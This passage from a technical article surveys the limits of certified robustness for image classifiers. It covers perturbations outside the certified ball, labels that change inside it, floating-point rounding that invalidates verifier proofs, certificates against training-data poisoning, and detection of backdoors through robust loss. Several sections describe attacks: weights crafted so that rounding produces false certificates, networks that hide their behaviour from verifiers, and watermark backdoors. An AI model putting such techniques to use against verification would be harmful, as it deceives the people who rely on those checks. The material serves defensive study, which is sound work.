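The method still reduces overfitting. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its final robust test error was 49.6%, compared with 53.9% for PGD training, and training took less than 6% longer. But PGD training with early stopping had a lower error, 46.9%. In tests that combined a small training sample with wrong labels and perturbed test images, the method's training loss was usually above its test loss, which wasn't true of the other methods. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) introduces another loss of this kind, which also reduced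 robust overfitting and had a higher robust test accuracy than the holistic loss.

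## What do these certificates leave out?

A certificate doesn't cover image changes outside the perturbation ball, and it doesn't show that the true class stays the same inside the ball. The proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, so it can fail when a computer rounds numbers. It also takes the trained network as given, so it doesn't protect against tampering with the training data.

### Changes outside the ball

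Real attackers don't have to stay within the ε-ball that a certificate covers. Mangal and colleagues list demonstrated physical attacks, including eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition, and patches that make a vehicle read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Innocent changes can fall outside the ball too. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn a pixel at the edge of a stroke from black to white, which is an ℓ∞ distance of 1. Raising ε to 1 to include such changes would not work, because with pixel values between 0 and 1, the ball would then contain every possible image.

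In another respect the ball is too large, because it allows the attacker to adjust every pixel independently. Someone who can only put a sticker on a road sign doesn't have that much control over the network's input.

Mangal and colleagues still defend norm-based certification as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, since a network that fails under imperceptible noise is unsafe whatever else it withstands. They also point out that the methods work for other changes to an image. A rotation, for example, depends only on the angle, so a verifier can work with an interval of angles instead of a ball of images. It could divide the range from −10 to 10 degrees into 200 steps, bound every pixel's value within each step, and pass the 200 boxes through the network as IBP does. If every box is certified for the correct class, every rotation in the range is too. The boxes also contain images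 that no rotation could produce, so the bounds may be loose.

Their other main argument is that nobody can define "looks the same" in a form that a proof could use. A second network could judge whether two images are similar, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the certificate worthless.

This explains why a proof needs a simple, explicit set of changes, but not why that set should be a norm ball. Mangal and colleagues cite experiments in which training for norm-based robustness also improved robustness to other changes. These results give reason to expect some benefit, but a certificate at ε = 0.1 does not prove robustness to rotations.

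If a network's certified accuracy on clean inputs from some distribution is 60%, no attacker who stays inside the ball can push its accuracy on that distribution below 60%. The theorem behind this guarantee assumes that the true class is constant within ε of every natural input.

### When the true class changes inside the ball

The assumption that small changes preserve an image's true class can fail. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made changes to images that altered their true class but not the predictions of leading networks, including certifiably robust ones. The changes were small enough for the networks to be provably robust to them, yet human labellers assigned the altered images to a different class, so the certificate guaranteed a wrong prediction for those images.

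The distance between two images is a poor guide to whether people see the same digit in both. Raising every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 2.8 and leaves the digit easy to read. Adding a bar of eight white pixels to the top of a 1 also moves it about 2.8, but can make it look like a 7. An ℓ2 ball large enough to include the first change is therefore practically large enough to include the second.

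Tramèr and colleagues also show that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make this problem worse. They trace overly invariant classifiers to features in standard datasets that predict the class but are more robust than they should be.

Suppose, for example, that each input has two coordinates and people judge its class only by whether the first is positive. In the data, one class always sits at (0.5, 2) and the other at (−0.5, −2), so the second coordinate also predicts the class perfectly. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1, a classifier that uses only the first coordinate isn't robust, because a change of 0.5 reaches its boundary. One that uses only the second is robust, so robust training favours it. But the ball around (0.5, 2) contains (−0.5, 2), which people would put in the other class. The certified classifier gets this input wrong, and no test on the original data would reveal the error.

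The obvious remedy is a smaller ε. In the example, any radius below 0.5 removes the conflict. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, each pixel changes by less than 1% of its range, so people are unlikely to see a different class. They are more likely to see one on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3.

Nobody can prove that a given radius is small enough to preserve an image's true class, because that class depends on human judgement. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between differently labelled images show only that training balls with different labels don't overlap. An altered image inside a ball is usually not in the dataset, and people may classify it differently from the image at the centre. A single ε for the whole dataset also has to be small enough for the image whose class is easiest to change.

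### Proofs in exact arithmetic and networks that round

Most verifiers prove a statement about a network that uses exact arithmetic. Real networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a limited number of digits. The rounding errors discussed earlier made a positive loss appear as zero, and rounding can also invalidate the certificate.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point error can make a verifier's robustness claims wrong in practice. For a trained network, they efficiently found inputs that contradicted the claims of a complete verifier. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

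The standard precaution is outward rounding. When a bound doesn't fit the number format, the verifier rounds it down if it is a lower bound and up if it is an upper bound. The resulting interval always contains the exact answer, but it may not contain the answer the deployed network computes, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions.

For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100 and five copies of 0.4. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 2 and then 102, without rounding. If it starts from 100, each addition gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100, so the total stays at 100. A verifier that adds the small numbers first gets an interval containing only 102, even with outward rounding. If the margin is this sum minus 101, the verifier proves a margin of 1, but a network that starts from 100 computes −1 and makes a wrong prediction.

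In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that outward rounding is enough if the verifier uses the same number format and order of operations as the deployed network, but that it can fail when the order is unknown or varies. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. In the example, a verifier that starts from 100 and rounds outward gets an interval from 100 to 105, which covers both results. But finding an order whose interval covers the results of all the others is difficult in general, and Szász and colleagues suspect it is NP-hard.

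One study tested eight verifiers on networks built to behave differently in different computing environments. One of these networks, a modified version of Wong and Kolter's robust MNIST network, classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit. None of the verifiers detected this kind of hidden behaviour when run in the format where the network behaved normally.

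The attacker in these experiments designs the network. The danger appears much smaller for honestly trained networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests the formally verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues, which makes no rounding errors of its own but assumes that the network makes none either. Murray found false certificates for all three of the certifier's original networks, but only at ℓ2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found none.

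The result changed when Murray altered the weights so that large numbers cancelled in exact arithmetic but left large rounding errors in practice. The altered MNIST network kept 98.33% test accuracy, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found an image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. For CIFAR-10, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. These counts are minimums, because the search could have missed others.

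A certified hinge loss of zero gives some protection against rounding, because it requires every proven margin to be at least 1 rather than just above zero. Rounding errors are usually far smaller than 1 in an honestly trained network, but they may not be if someone chose the weights deliberately.

A more reliable remedy is to bound the rounding error and include it in the certificate. Suppose rounding changes the margin by at most η at every input in the ball, and the exact margin has Lipschitz constant $K$. The computed margin $\hat m$ at the original input may be too high by η, and the computed margin at a perturbed input may be too low by η. The prediction therefore stays the same if

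$$\hat m > K\varepsilon + 2\eta.$$

Murray develops a certifier on this principle, with a machine-checked proof of the theory. The certifier also rules out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the format. It takes milliseconds per input and rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. The stricter check greatly reduced the number of correct certificates only on CIFAR-10, and measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the lost certificates.

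### Certificates against tampered training data

A zero-loss guarantee takes the training examples and their labels as given, so it can be valid even if an attacker has changed the labels. Protecting against tampering requires a different kind of certificate, which covers every network the altered data could have produced.

Let $D$ be the training set, $\mathcal D$ the collection of all altered versions that the attacker could create, and $A(D')$ the network that results from training on $D'$. A prediction $y$ for an input $x$ has a certificate against tampering if

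$$f_{A(D')}(x) = y \quad \text{for every } D' \in \mathcal D.$$

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) proves this condition together with ordinary robustness, so the prediction must be $y$ for every altered training set and every perturbed version of $x$. Ordinary certified training covers many inputs to one finished network, while FullCert also has to cover infinitely many possible networks.

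FullCert does this by applying interval arithmetic to training itself. Every training input becomes a small box. The program passes these boxes through the network, calculates an interval for each parameter's gradient, and updates the parameters, which also become intervals. After the last step, the intervals contain the parameters of every network the attacker could have produced.

The intervals grow quickly. Suppose training fits a single parameter $w$ to a single training value $v$ with the update

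$$w' = w - 0.5\,(w - v).$$

The attacker can set $v$ anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, and $w$ starts at 0. After ten steps, the true range of $w$ is about 0.90 to 1.10. Interval arithmetic gives −4.67 to 6.67, because it treats the two copies of $w$ in the update as if they could vary independently. In general, each update widens the parameter interval by the step size times the width of the gradient interval, so the parameter intervals never shrink.

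*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) removes this source of error. It takes the parameters' ranges before a training step and uses an optimisation solver to find the smallest and largest value each parameter can have after the step. In the example, this gives the true range of 0.90 to 1.10. For a network with several parameters, the ranges are still wider than the true ones, because the method discards information about how the parameters depend on one another after each step. It also has to solve two hard optimisation problems per parameter at every step, which limits it to small networks.

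*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to attackers who remove examples or replace them with anything they like. A replaced example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so training has to keep every entry of each example's gradient between −κ and κ, for some chosen value κ. For given parameters, replacing one example can then change each entry of the summed gradient by at most 2κ. With κ = 0.1 and 10 replaced examples in a batch of 1,000, each entry of the average gradient changes by at most 0.002.

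The table shows certified accuracy on a simple dataset with two crescent-shaped classes in a plane. The attacker can move every training point by up to the stated ℓ∞ radius. The second row uses an earlier version of Abstract Gradient Training.

| Method | Radius 0.0001 | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullCert | 83.9% | 82.2% | 71.5% |
| Abstract Gradient Training | 83.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% |
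| MIBP-Cert | 83.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

Tighter bounds make little difference at the two smaller radii but matter at the largest. Images are much harder to certify. For a model trained from scratch to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, FullCert certified 60% of test images at a radius of 0.0001, while guessing would be right about half the time. Wong and Kolter used a radius a thousand times larger for ordinary certificates on MNIST.

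Sosnin and colleagues measured how much longer tighter bounds take to compute, using a ten-parameter model and 128 training examples, one of which could have a flipped label. Solving for the whole training run at once took 3,240 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 15.3. Using intervals took only 2.2 seconds, but the total width was 339.7.

They also tested a retinal-scan network that had already been trained on some diseases and was learning to recognise another as abnormal. Each batch of 6,000 scans contained 3,000 of the new disease. Certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch.

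Another method divides the training set into separate parts, trains a network on each, and predicts the class with the most votes. A flipped label affects only one network, so it can reduce the winning class's lead by at most two votes. If that lead is 201 votes, flipping 100 labels can't change the prediction. On MNIST, this method gave stronger guarantees against flipped labels than Abstract Gradient Training in every case that Sosnin and colleagues compared. But it needed 3,000 networks and about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

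These certificates don't always show that a prediction is right. Sosnin and colleagues call a prediction certified stable if no allowed tampering could change it, and certified correct if it also matches the true label. Abstract Gradient Training's certificates cover only attackers who can't influence the order of the training data, the starting parameters or settings such as the step size. FullCert's program doesn't account for floating-point rounding, although Lorenz and colleagues believe the effect is negligible in practice.

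Stability certificates are useful even when no one is attacking the model. One test of MIBP-Cert used a health survey of 714 people over 50, some of whom had declined to answer questions about their mental health. For 98.6% of test cases, the model's prediction would have been the same whatever the missing answers were. When the method allowed for people overstating their mental health, the share fell to 91.5%. The model was right in only 56.3% of cases, so many of the stable predictions were wrong.

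### Robust loss as a warning sign

A high robust loss can reveal some kinds of tampering even without such a certificate. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies backdoor attacks, in which the attacker adds training examples that carry a watermark and a wrong label. A network trained on them behaves normally on clean inputs but predicts the attacker's chosen class whenever the watermark is present. Its ordinary training error can be zero, so the usual checks don't detect the attack.

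Robust training can expose the conflict if the watermark is one of the allowed perturbations. Suppose two classes are equally common and 5% of the training examples have both a watermark and the wrong label. A classifier that ignores the watermark gets these examples wrong, so its robust training error is at least 5%. One that responds to it fits them, but adding the watermark to a clean example of the other class changes its prediction. That affects about half of the clean examples, so its robust error is about 47%. With enough data, no classifier can get close to zero robust training error.

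Manoj and Blum prove that with enough examples, a learner can, with high probability, either find a classifier that resists the backdoor or reject the training set as corrupted. The learner must be given a set of perturbations that includes the watermark and be able to minimise the worst-case error exactly. The theorem also assumes that the worst-case errors of the available classifiers have a finite VC dimension. In a trial on MNIST, robust training loss rose with the share of tampered examples, and the networks with low robust training loss also had low robust loss on test data. They leave open how well the method works for deep learning in general.

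The warning can fail if the watermark doesn't fit in the perturbation ball, because a network could then have zero robust loss on the tampered training set and still contain the backdoor. Manoj and Blum cite work in which altering one pixel was enough to create a backdoor. Changing a pixel from black to white is an ℓ∞ change of 1, which is far outside the usual balls.

A high loss can also have causes other than tampering, such as a radius that is too large, loose bounds or a network that is too small. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a robust training error of 7% on ordinary data. Someone would notice an extra 5% from tampering only if they already knew what error to expect from clean data.
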